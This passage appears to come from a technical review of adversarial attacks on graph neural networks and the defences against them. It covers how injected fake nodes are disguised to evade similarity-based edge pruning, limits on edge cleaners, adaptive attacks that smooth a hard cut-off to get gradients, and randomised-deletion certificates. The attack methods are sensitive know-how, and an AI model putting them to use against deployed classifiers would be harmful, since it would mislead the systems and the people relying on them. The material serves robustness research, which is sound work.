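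$$\min_{\mathcal{G}'}\ L_{\text{atk}}(\mathcal{G}') - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{w\in V_{\text{atk}}} h_w$$

Here $L_{\text{atk}}$ falls as the model makes more mistakes, and $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of fake nodes. The homophily measure $h_w$, defined earlier, is the similarity between a node's features and the pooled features of its neighbours. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker will give up for a higher similarity, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary attack that ignores similarity.

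An attacker can sometimes disguise malicious edges by adding just one more fake node. Suppose a target and its three real neighbours all have the features (0.9, 0.3), and the classifier predicts class A if the average of the second feature across the target and its neighbours is positive. The first feature doesn't affect the prediction. An attacker who doesn't care about detection might use fake nodes with the features (0, −0.94). Two of them change the prediction, but their similarity to the target is −0.32, so almost any threshold would catch them. Fake nodes with the features (0.9, −0.5) have a similarity of 0.68, and three of them are enough to change the prediction.

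According to the third theorem, under the assumptions of the second, HAO disturbs the distribution of homophily no more than the ordinary attack and does at least as much damage to a defender who prunes by similarity. The theorem is stated for every positive $\lambda$, which is too broad, because if this weight is large enough, the fake nodes will resemble their targets and help the classifier. The proof also uses features for which the changes that increase damage are exactly those that reduce similarity. Real nodes have hundreds of features, and a classifier doesn't weight them all as cosine similarity does, so an attacker has more ways to increase damage without reducing similarity than the proof allows.

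HAO compares a fake node with its neighbours as a group, so individual malicious edges can still look implausible. For example, a fake node with the features (1, 1), linked to targets with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), has a homophily of 1 but a similarity of only 0.71 to each target. Chen and colleagues also define a measure for single edges, but prefer the group measure because it includes the degree weighting that a GCN uses.

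### Accuracy with and without the constraint

The experiments use transfer attacks under the benchmark's rules. The next table gives GNNGuard's accuracy in percent under PGD, which here links fake nodes at random and sets their features by repeated gradient steps. The attacker targets all test nodes on the first three graphs and 800 selected test nodes on the others. The Computers graph links products that customers buy together.

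| Graph | No attack | PGD | PGD with HAO | Classifier that ignores edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | 83.6 | 83.1 | 44.0 | 61.8 |
| grb-citeseer | 74.8 | 74.7 | 33.8 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 91.6 | 84.9 | 54.3 | 84.1 |
| OGB-arXiv | 69.4 | 69.2 | 13.9 | 52.5 |
| grb-aminer | 57.3 | 53.2 | 34.6 | 32.8 |
| grb-reddit | 94.1 | 92.4 | 56.4 | 70.7 |

The ordinary attack barely affects GNNGuard on most of these graphs. Adding HAO makes the attack so damaging that, on five of the six, the defender would have done better to ignore the graph and classify each node from its own features. On grb-reddit, the attacker needed at most 30,000 malicious edges, about 0.26% of the number of genuine edges.

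To run GNNGuard's similarity rule on large graphs, Chen and colleagues wrote a version that computes one similarity per existing edge. On grb-cora, it trained more than twenty times faster than the original, with nearly the same accuracy. This confirms that GNNGuard's memory problems came from its implementation, and it means that a similarity rule can fail on a large graph for a more basic reason than lack of memory.

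Other defences lost much less under the same attack, as the following results for grb-cora show. RGAT is an attention network that drops dissimilar neighbours and normalises its layers.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | PGD with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 83.6 | 83.1 | 44.0 |
| RGAT | 85.7 | 79.3 | 52.6 |
| GNNGuard with adversarial training | 85.6 | 85.4 | 54.0 |
| GNNGuard with adversarial training and layer normalisation | 83.5 | 82.5 | 78.0 |
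| GCN with adversarial training and layer normalisation | 86.4 | 71.1 | 71.1 |

The accuracy of the best simple similarity-based defender therefore fell from 83.1% to 52.6%. When Chen and colleagues combined HAO with a more careful choice of targets, it fell to 42.2%. But the combination of pruning, adversarial training and layer normalisation still reached 78.0% under PGD with HAO. The GCN in the last row, which prunes nothing, was equally accurate under both attacks, so the disguise did not help the attacker against it.

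This also explains why the average over all 38 models on grb-cora falls only from 61.1% to 56.6%, since just 12 of them prune by similarity.

Making malicious edges look ordinary can weaken an attack considerably. Chen and colleagues found that HAO did less damage to an undefended GCN as they gave more weight to similarity. On the Computers graph, an attention network with layer normalisation was 52.2% accurate under the attack without HAO and 69.2% accurate with it. But HAO lowered the accuracy of another attention network on the same graph, which used adversarial training and input normalisation, from 82.3% to 69.8%. An attacker who doesn't know the defence therefore can't be sure whether the disguise will help.

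All these experiments also let the attacker choose any feature values within the permitted range. In a citation network whose features come from abstracts, a real attacker would have to write an abstract that produces those values, and there may be no readable text that does. This probably makes extreme features harder to use than ordinary ones, since an attacker can imitate a real abstract.

### A limit on judging edges one at a time

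No cleaner can separate genuine and malicious edges that look alike in every respect it examines. Total variation distance makes this precise. Suppose a cleaner decides about each edge separately, using some evidence $x$, such as the representations of its two ends. Let $p(x)$ be the share of genuine edges with evidence $x$, and $q(x)$ the share of malicious ones. The distance between the two distributions is

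$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

It is 0 if every kind of evidence is equally common among genuine and malicious edges, and 1 if no kind occurs in both groups. For continuous evidence, the sum becomes an integral.

Let $\delta(x)$ be the probability that the cleaner deletes an edge with evidence $x$. The malicious removal rate $r$ is then the sum of $q(x)\delta(x)$, and the normal-edge loss $\ell$ is the sum of $p(x)\delta(x)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

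$$r - \ell = \sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,\delta(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,q(x)>p(x)} \big(q(x)-p(x)\big) = \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

The sum is largest when the cleaner deletes exactly the edges whose evidence is more common among malicious edges. The final step holds because $p$ and $q$ each add up to 1, so the total excess of $q$ over $p$ equals the total excess of $p$ over $q$.

At a distance of 0.1, a defender willing to lose 5% of the genuine edges can therefore remove at most 15% of the malicious ones. On grb-cora with the benchmark's full budget of 1,200 malicious edges, at least 1,020 would remain. The malicious share of edges would fall only from 18.9% to 17.3%.

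The cleaner may not be able to remove even 15% of the malicious edges. Suppose it can see only whether two papers share a topic, and that 80% of genuine edges and 70% of malicious ones join papers on the same topic, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.1. Deleting every edge between papers on different topics removes 30% of the malicious edges and 20% of the genuine ones. To lose only 5% of the genuine edges, the cleaner has to delete a random quarter of these cross-topic edges, which removes only 7.5% of the malicious ones. It can reach 15% only if it can recognise some kind of edge that makes up 5% of the genuine edges and 15% of the malicious ones.

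The limit applies to both hand-written rules and neural networks. More training can bring a cleaner closer to the limit but not past it, because the cleaner computes its score from the evidence and adds no information. Only using more evidence can raise the limit.

For DMGAN on grb-cora, the difference between the two rates was 0.303 at attack intensity I and fell steadily to 0.177 at intensity V. The distance between the two distributions of evidence must be at least as large as the difference a cleaner achieves, so these figures are lower bounds on that distance. They don't show how much better DMGAN could do with another cut-off. If its scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, the best cut-offs would give differences of about 0.45 and 0.30 at intensities I and V, but would delete 27% and 35% of the genuine edges.

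These figures come from FGSM, which is not designed to make malicious edges look ordinary. If an attack reduced the distance to 0.1, DMGAN could remove at most 17.4% of malicious edges while keeping its loss at the intensity V level of 7.4%.

### Genuine edges between dissimilar nodes

Many genuine edges also join dissimilar nodes, which makes malicious edges harder to tell apart from genuine ones even before the attacker disguises them.

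If an attacker always links nodes with different labels, and a cleaner knows every node's label but nothing else, the distance between malicious and genuine edges, to that cleaner, equals the share of genuine edges that join nodes with the same label. By Chen and colleagues' figures, this share is 0.81 on grb-cora and 0.65 on grb-aminer. It is only 0.23 on Squirrel, a graph whose linked nodes mostly have different labels, so even a crude attacker is hard to detect there.

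Linked nodes can have similar features even when their labels differ, however. On Chameleon, another graph of this kind, only 26% of edges join nodes with the same label, but the average homophily measured from features is 0.62, slightly higher than grb-cora's 0.59. Chen and colleagues were surprised that HAO still helped the attacker on such graphs. On Chameleon, it lowered the accuracy of the best similarity-based defender from 61.9% to 52.8% under PGD. They suggest that graph neural networks learn some hidden form of homophily, but a simpler explanation fits the figures. HAO and the defenders it fools both use features, and linked nodes on Chameleon have similar features.

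The average over all models on Chameleon moved the other way, from 33.2% to 38.0%, so the disguise made the attack weaker overall.

### Evidence from several edges

The limit for single edges doesn't apply to a cleaner that considers a node's edges together. Suppose a recognisable kind of edge makes up 5% of genuine edges and 15% of malicious ones. Among nodes with 20 edges each, a real node with only genuine edges has one edge of this kind on average, and a fake node with only malicious edges has three. If the edges are independent, a rule that flags every node with at least three of them flags 60% of the fake nodes and 7.5% of the real ones. A defender who judged each edge separately could remove only 15% of the malicious edges, and would lose 5% of the genuine ones.

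The distance between the two kinds of node, measured by this count alone, is 0.56, compared with 0.1 for single edges. But it shrinks to 0.18 when each node has only two edges, so an attacker can hide by spreading the same edges over more fake nodes. On grb-cora, 1,200 malicious edges would then take 600 fake nodes instead of 60. An attacker could also avoid repeating the same giveaway on one node, which would break the assumption of independence. A mistake also does more harm when it removes all 20 of a real node's edges.

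A defender can also group edges by target. If one in five genuine citations joins papers on different topics, a single such citation is unremarkable. A paper with three of them among its six citations is less common, but about 10% of real papers with six citations would have at least that many by chance. The defender therefore needs more evidence before deleting those edges.

In *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that feature similarity alone gives biased judgments because it ignores how nodes interact. Their defence against poisoning attacks, CHAGNN, uses predicted labels to take the wider neighbourhood into account. It trains a GCN on the corrupted graph and looks for edges at unlabeled nodes whose ends have different predicted classes. It deletes some of these edges, continues training on the cleaner graph,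 and repeats the process.

CHAGNN is more likely to remove edges whose ends have very different class probabilities. Zhu and colleagues give the example of three nodes with probabilities (0.99, 0.01), (0.49, 0.51) and (0.01, 0.99). The first node's predicted class differs from that of the other two, but it disagrees far more strongly with the third. They measure this disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. The divergence is about 0.29 between the first and second nodes and 0.92 between the first and third. CHAGNN chooses edges to remove at random, with weights proportional to the exponential of the divergence, so an edge between the first and third nodes is less than twice as likely to be removed as one between the first and second.

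They also compare the cost of deleting a good edge with the benefit of deleting a bad one, for a linear GCN on an idealised graph where every node has the same degree. If $h_0$ is the share of a node's original edges that lead to its own class and $h_1$ the share that lead to the other, their formula simplifies for two classes to

$$\frac{\text{cost of deleting an edge within the class}}{\text{benefit of deleting an edge between classes}} = \frac{1-(h_0-h_1)}{1+(h_0-h_1)}$$

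With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.25, so one useful deletion offsets four mistakes. By this measure, even the weak cleaner in the earlier example is worth using during an attack. It removes 180 malicious edges and about 257 genuine ones, and those 257 mistakes cancel the benefit of about 64 useful deletions. Without an attack, there is far less benefit to offset the mistakes.

The same ratio helps when the predicted labels are poor. Suppose each prediction is right 80% of the time, errors are independent, and 80% of edges join nodes of the same class. Then 65% of the edges with conflicting predictions join nodes of the same class. In this idealised model, deleting every edge with conflicting predictions would still do about twice as much good as harm.

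But errors are unlikely to be independent under attack. In the two-feature example, the disguised fake node has −0.5 in the feature that decides the class, so its own features point to class B. If it is connected to twenty targets with 0.3 in that feature, one round of averaging gives it 0.26, and the GCN predicts class A. Three such nodes change a target's prediction to B. The target's predicted label then differs from those of its three fake neighbours, and also from those of its three real neighbours if the model still classifies them correctly. In that case, all six edges look equally suspicious when judged by predicted labels.

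### DRAGON against HAO

Yuan and colleagues report that DRAGON's accuracy at attack intensity V is 48.1% under HAO and 48.8% under FGSM. They don't name the dataset, but the FGSM figure matches their result on Flickr, where DRAGON scores 52.7% without an attack. The 0.7-point difference between the attacks is well within the variation between runs, since the Flickr result has a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

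This is encouraging for DRAGON as a whole, but it doesn't show that DMGAN recognises disguised edges. On Flickr under FGSM, the noisy classifier scored 47.7% without a cleaner. If HAO harmed that classifier about as much as FGSM did, we might see 48.1% even if the cleaner removed almost nothing. HAO may also have been less harmful than FGSM, as it often is to models that don't prune by similarity. The published attack settings don't include $\lambda$, so it is unclear how well disguised the fake nodes were.

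Yuan and colleagues also plot accuracy under HAO for all five benchmark graphs. The results for grb-cora and grb-citeseer are especially interesting because DRAGON uses GNNGuard there, and HAO is designed to evade such defences. But these plots also describe the complete system, and Yuan and colleagues report removal rates only for FGSM. Measuring those rates under HAO at several values of $\lambda$ would show how quickly DMGAN's advantage disappears as the fake nodes become more ordinary.

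They put less emphasis on disguise because they doubt that real attackers need it in online networks, where new accounts appear all the time. They cite a 2020 news report for their figure of 20% bots on social platforms. In the heaviest attack on grb-cora, about the same proportion of nodes are fake (675 of 3,355).

Chen and colleagues are more concerned that unrestricted attacks mislead research by making simple defenses look more robust than they are. Such an attack might make medical papers cite large numbers of linguistics papers, which a simple rule can detect. GNNGuard's collapse under HAO supports this concern.

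A real attacker with many accounts could create many fake nodes and make each one resemble the target. In the two-feature example, fake nodes at (0.9, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.91 to the target, and thirteen of them together still change its prediction.

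## Attackers who know the cleaner

An attacker using HAO assumes only that the defender deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. An attacker who has a copy of the cleaner can check the score of every malicious edge in advance and adjust the fake nodes until the cleaner keeps their edges. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the defence and builds the attack to defeat it.

Getting such a copy isn't hard for DRAGON. Yuan and colleagues have published their code, and DMGAN trains on the graph alone, without labels. Under the benchmark's rules the attacker has the whole graph, so they could train a similar cleaner themselves. Its scores would differ somewhat from the defender's, but the attacker could allow for that by aiming for scores well above the cut-off.

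Adaptive tests are also useful when real attackers know less, because a defence may resist one kind of attack and fail against another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Seven defences retested

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, 2023) surveyed 49 published defences and found that hardly any had been tested against an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they chose seven defences, usually the most cited of each type, and then designed attacks against each one. The seven included Jaccard pruning, the low-rank SVD defence and GNNGuard, but no auto-encoder of the kind used in DRAGON.

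The attacks changed edges in two citation networks, Cora ML and CiteSeer. To test the defences fairly, Mujkanovic and colleagues first retuned them to be more robust without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They retuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

On average, robustness was 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. In the tests that targeted all test nodes together, robustness meant a defence's lead in accuracy over a classifier that ignores edges, added up over many attack budgets. For example, if that classifier scores 60% and a defence falls from 75% to 69%, its lead shrinks from 15 points to 9, a 40% drop.

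Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN when each model faced the strongest attack found against it. The SVD defence did worst, with accuracy on Cora ML falling below 24% after an attack that changed only 2% of the edges.

That attack had to get around a technical obstacle. Most strong attacks follow gradients, which show how a small change to each input would affect the model's error, and the gradients of a singular value decomposition are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the decomposition with an approximation:

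$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W(A)$$

Here LRA is the low-rank version of a graph, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W(A)$ gives more weight to edges that fit the clean graph's strongest patterns. The attacker uses the approximation to choose edges, then tests them on the real defence. A first working version of this attack took about three days. The one for Jaccard pruning took half an hour, since an attacker can restrict the search to edges that pass the filter.

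Mujkanovic and colleagues also tried each attack on the other models. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the most damaging attack was the one designed for the model being tested. They published the attacked graphs as a quick first check for new defences, but warned that passing it proves little. The SVD defence would have partly passed if the collection had included only graphs made to defeat other models.

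### DRAGON's two tests on Cora

Yuan and colleagues don't make adaptive attacks a main part of their evaluation. They argue that existing ones mostly change edges, don't scale beyond small graphs, and would be hard to optimise against DMGAN because its pruning step is not differentiable. They do report one comparison on Cora, using attacks they attribute to Entezari and colleagues and to Mujkanovic and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent.

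| Source of the attack | Undefended | SVD | ProGNN | GNNGuard | GARNET | Soft-Median-GDC | DRAGON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entezari and colleagues | 74.77 | 26.03 | 69.88 | 74.80 | 77.71 | 77.62 | 80.28 |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | 75.32 | 20.11 | 74.87 | 72.53 | 75.27 | 77.15 | 79.92 |

DRAGON has the highest accuracy in both tests, by 2.6 and 2.8 points. But Yuan and colleagues do not state which model the attacker targeted, and the results suggest that it was the SVD defence. In both rows, that defence's accuracy collapses while the undefended model's stays at about 75%. By contrast, in their separate test with ordinary edge modification attacks, the SVD defence was 13 and 8 points ahead of a GCN.

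Yuan and colleagues blame the attacks' poor scaling on the computation needed to find all the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. That computation matters for an attack on a low-rank defence but not for one on DMGAN. They also don't describe a way to get gradients past the pruning step. The figures of 80.28% and 79.92% therefore most likely come from transfer attacks, which were made for another model. The attacks also changed edges between existing nodes, so neither figure measures how DRAGON handles fake nodes added by an attacker who knows the cleaner.

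The claim about scale is too broad in any case, because Mujkanovic and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on a citation network of about 170,000 nodes, nearly twice the size of grb-flickr.

### What a hard cut-off hides

If DMGAN's cut-off is 0.3 and a malicious edge scores 0.60, a small change to the fake node might lower the score to 0.59, but DMGAN still keeps the edge and the change in score doesn't affect the prediction. The gradient of the keep-or-delete decision is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to tell when an edge is about to be deleted.

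Suppose each step of an attack makes a fake node more harmful but lowers the score of one of its edges by 0.05. If the score starts at 0.60, the attacker can take six steps, but a seventh would push the edge below the cut-off. An attacker who can see the scores has a reason to stop at six, unlike one working on a substitute model without a cleaner.

The missing gradient is only a small part of what the attacker needs. The classifier still provides gradients for the features of any fake node whose edges survive. The scores themselves are smooth too, because DMGAN computes them with an ordinary neural network. Only the final comparison with the cut-off is abrupt, and the attacker can replace it with a gradual one:

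$$\tilde{w}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{s_{ij}-\tau}{T}\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the edge's score, $\tau$ is the cut-off, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $T$ controls how gradual the change is. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $T = 0.1$, a score of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.38 and a score of 0.35 gives 0.62. Raising the score now always raises the weight, so the attacker knows which way to adjust the node.

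Athalye and colleagues developed this kind of substitution for image classifiers. They run the real defence to get the prediction and use the smooth replacement only when computing gradients. Using the replacement for both steps made some attacks much weaker or useless. If a cleaning step returns something close to its input, an attacker can more simply compute the gradient as if the step changed nothing. That would be a fairly good approximation for DMGAN, which kept most edges of both kinds in tests on grb-cora.

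"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine image defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on gradients the attacker could not use. The paper's attacks cut the accuracy of six of those seven to between 0% and 9%, and succeeded only partly against the last. These were image classifiers, so the results don't directly measure how well graph defences work, but several of the defences had the same basic design as DRAGON, with a cleaning step or added noise protecting an ordinary classifier.

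An attacker can also work without gradients, using only the model's outputs. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues tried every possible change to one nearby edge, kept the most damaging and repeated the process until the prediction changed or the budget ran out. This was usually their most effective attack on single nodes. On grb-cora, choosing 1,200 malicious edges this way, with 804 test nodes to consider each time, would take just under a million runs, or less than three hours if each run took a hundredth of a second. The attacker would still have to choose the fake nodes' features, and could try copying those of real papers.

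DRAGON's noisy classifier creates a separate difficulty for attackers, because the gradient changes with every random draw. They usually respond by averaging the gradient over many draws. Averaging 100 draws reduces the random error to a tenth of that in a single draw. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that image defences based on noise often appear robust mostly because the noise disrupts the attacker's gradients.

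Yuan and colleagues computed their injection attacks on a substitute GCN, without using DRAGON's gradients. DRAGON's main results therefore can't be explained by its pruning or noise disrupting those gradients. DRAGON does resist these attacks, but it is unknown how well it would resist attacks aimed at it.

On grb-cora, DRAGON's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points as the number of fake nodes rose from 135 to 675, which suggests that the attacks were far from the worst possible. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign of a poor test when a much larger attack does hardly any more damage. An attacker who knew the model would probably find a better use for 540 extra nodes. A larger drop would not have proved that the test was sound, since Popovic and colleagues argue that a defence can pass all the usual checks and still get its robustness from unusable gradients.

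### GPR-GAE under direct attack

GPR-GAE never rounds its edge weights, so an attacker can compute gradients through the cleaner and the classifier together. Lee and Park ran this attack on Cora, assuming the attacker fully knew both. The table gives accuracy in percent under PRBCD at three budgets, defined as in the transfer tests. The attacker computed a new attack for each model.

| Model | No attack | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
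|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 80.3 | 64.0 | 51.7 | 34.6 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
| GPR-GAE with GCN | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 |

At the largest budget, the attack lowers the GCN's accuracy by 50.1 percentage points without a cleaner and by 18.1 points when GPR-GAE cleans the graph first. GPR-GAE therefore prevents almost two thirds of the loss, and it doesn't lower accuracy on the unattacked graph. The choice of classifier makes little difference. Three other ordinary classifiers used with GPR-GAE had accuracies between 59.9% and 64.3% at this budget.

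This is much better evidence than a transfer attack, but a loss of 18 points is still large for an attack of this size. If the test nodes, which are 10% of the graph's nodes, have the average number of edges, the attacker changed about 264 edges, roughly one per test node. When Lee and Park limited how many edges the attacker could change around each node, GPR-GAE with the GCN scored 72.5% at the same budget.

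To make the attack strong, they also tried eight loss functions, which define what the attacker maximises, and three block sizes, which set how many possible edges the attack considers at a time. The plain margin loss, based on how far the correct class is ahead of its closest rival, worked best against GPR-GAE. Against the other defences they used a version that flattens out for nodes the model already gets badly wrong. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend the flattening kind for attacks on many nodes, because the plain margin can waste effort on nodes that are already misclassified. Following that advice here would have made GPR-GAE look more robust than it is.

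A stronger attack may still exist. Athalye and colleagues warn that running a network repeatedly as a defence can shrink gradients to almost nothing, and GPR-GAE makes up to five passes. In Lee and Park's measurements on Cora, one pass reduced the difference between two randomly corrupted graphs to at most 40% of its original size. If every pass shrank the effect of a change in edge weights by that factor, about 1% would remain after five. An attacker can scale up a gradient that shrinks evenly, but cannot recover the right direction if some parts shrink much more than others. One test for this, which Lee and Park do not mention trying, is to run all five passes for the prediction but only one to compute the gradient.

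Their comparison also leaves out a classifier that ignores edges, which Mujkanovic and colleagues used as a baseline to decide when an attacked graph is no longer useful. Without it, we can't tell how much the graph still helps GPR-GAE at the largest attack budget.

On OGB-arXiv, the largest graph, Lee and Park ran only transfer attacks because direct ones needed too much memory. A direct attack has to store the 512 numbers that the cleaner computes for each edge, including every edge the attack is considering. With 1.16 million genuine edges and the block size of 3 million they used for this graph, storing these numbers in both directions for five passes would take about 85 GB. Their graphics card had 80 GB, and the attack also needs to store other values.

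Lee and Park suggest that this could count as an advantage for the defender, but it is not a reliable one. An attacker could use smaller blocks, spread the work over several cards, or discard the intermediate numbers and recompute them when needed. The last option is common in training large networks and takes extra time rather than extra memory. Transfer attacks already did most of their damage on this graph despite the cleaner, so the missing test could well have produced even lower accuracy.

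### A convincing test with injected nodes

No result described so far combines fake nodes with an attacker who knows the cleaner. Such a test would optimise the fake nodes' edges and features through the cleaner and the classifier together. For DRAGON, the attacker's objective could be

$$\max_{X_w,\,E_w}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(C(G'))\big) - \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in E_w} \max\big(0,\ \tau + m - s_{ij}\big)$$

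where $X_w$ and $E_w$ are the features and edges of the fake nodes, $C$ is the cleaner, $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error. The second term penalises malicious edges that score too low, and $m$ is a safety margin above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3 and a margin of 0.05, an edge scoring 0.25 adds 0.10 to the penalty before weighting by $\lambda$, while an edge scoring 0.50 adds nothing. This resembles HAO, but with DMGAN's own score in place of a general measure of similarity. The attacker would average the gradients over DRAGON's noise and then evaluate the finished attack on the unmodified system, hard cut-off included.

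The test should also let the attacker try to make the cleaner delete genuine edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard and two other defences. An attacker who can only inject nodes can't delete edges directly, but might cause DMGAN to delete them. In the running example, two fake neighbours pull the target's average away from its real neighbours' features, so a decoder that relies on similarity between nodes may reject the target's real citations. DMGAN deleted more genuine edges as the attacks on grb-cora grew, even though those attacks weren't designed to cause this.

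For this reason, the experimenter should report the malicious removal rate and the normal-edge loss alongside accuracy at every attack intensity, starting within the benchmark's limit on fake nodes. Running the same attack on the cleaner alone, the noisy classifier alone and both together would show which part had failed. A transfer attack with the same budget is a useful check on the adaptive attack, which is clearly badly tuned if it does less damage.

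DRAGON's existing results give a rough idea of how much accuracy would be lost if an attacker evaded DMGAN. If every malicious edge got past it and the fake nodes remained just as harmful, the system would depend on its noisy classifier. At intensity V, removing DMGAN lowered accuracy by only about one point on Flickr but by 13 on AMiner. The actual loss could be smaller, since disguised nodes usually do less damage, or larger, since the attacker could also adapt to the noise.

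### Guarantees that hold for every attack

Even a strong adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger one may exist. GPR-GAE's worst-case accuracy on Cora at budget 0.5 is therefore 61.3% or lower. A certificate gives a lower limit, because it is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction, however much the attacker knows.

One way to obtain a certificate is to delete edges at random, classify the node, repeat this many times and take the most frequent answer. Let $p$ be the probability of deleting each edge, and suppose the classifier takes a plain average over a node and its immediate neighbours. If an attacker links $m$ fake nodes to the target, all $m$ edges disappear with probability $p^m$, and the votes are then distributed as they would be on the clean graph. In the worst case, every other vote goes to the closest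 rival. The correct class still wins if

$$p^m > \frac{1}{1 + P_A - P_B}$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of votes for the correct class and its closest rival on the clean graph. The fake nodes' features don't appear in the condition, so it makes no difference how extreme or well disguised they are.

However, random deletion also removes genuine edges. The next table assumes a lead of 0.8 in the votes and a target with three real neighbours.

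| Fake neighbours to withstand | Share of edges to delete | Real neighbours left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.1 |
| 60 | 99% | 0.03 |

The last row matters because the benchmark allows an attacker on grb-cora to link all 60 fake nodes to one target. Deleting 99% of the edges leaves the classifier with little more than the target's own features. In Chen and colleagues' tests on this graph, a classifier that ignores edges scored about 22 points lower than GNNGuard did without an attack, so full protection of this kind might reduce accuracy by about that much.

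An attacker who wants to mislead many nodes has to divide the budget among them, so protecting each node against the whole budget is stricter than necessary. With 1,200 malicious edges, an attacker can give three or more fake neighbours to at most 400 of the 804 test nodes. If every node had a lead of 0.8 with 75% of edges deleted, at least 404 predictions would be safe. But a lead that large is hard to achieve, because a node with three real neighbours would lose all of them in about 41% of the random trials.

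A defender could combine random deletion with a learned cleaner. If DMGAN runs first, however, fake nodes can influence which genuine edges it deletes, so the votes may differ from those on the clean graph even when no malicious edges remain. Running DMGAN after each random deletion avoids this problem, but the count $m$ must then include malicious edges at the target's neighbours, because they also affect the scores of the target's edges. The defender therefore has to delete even more of the graph to get the same guarantee.
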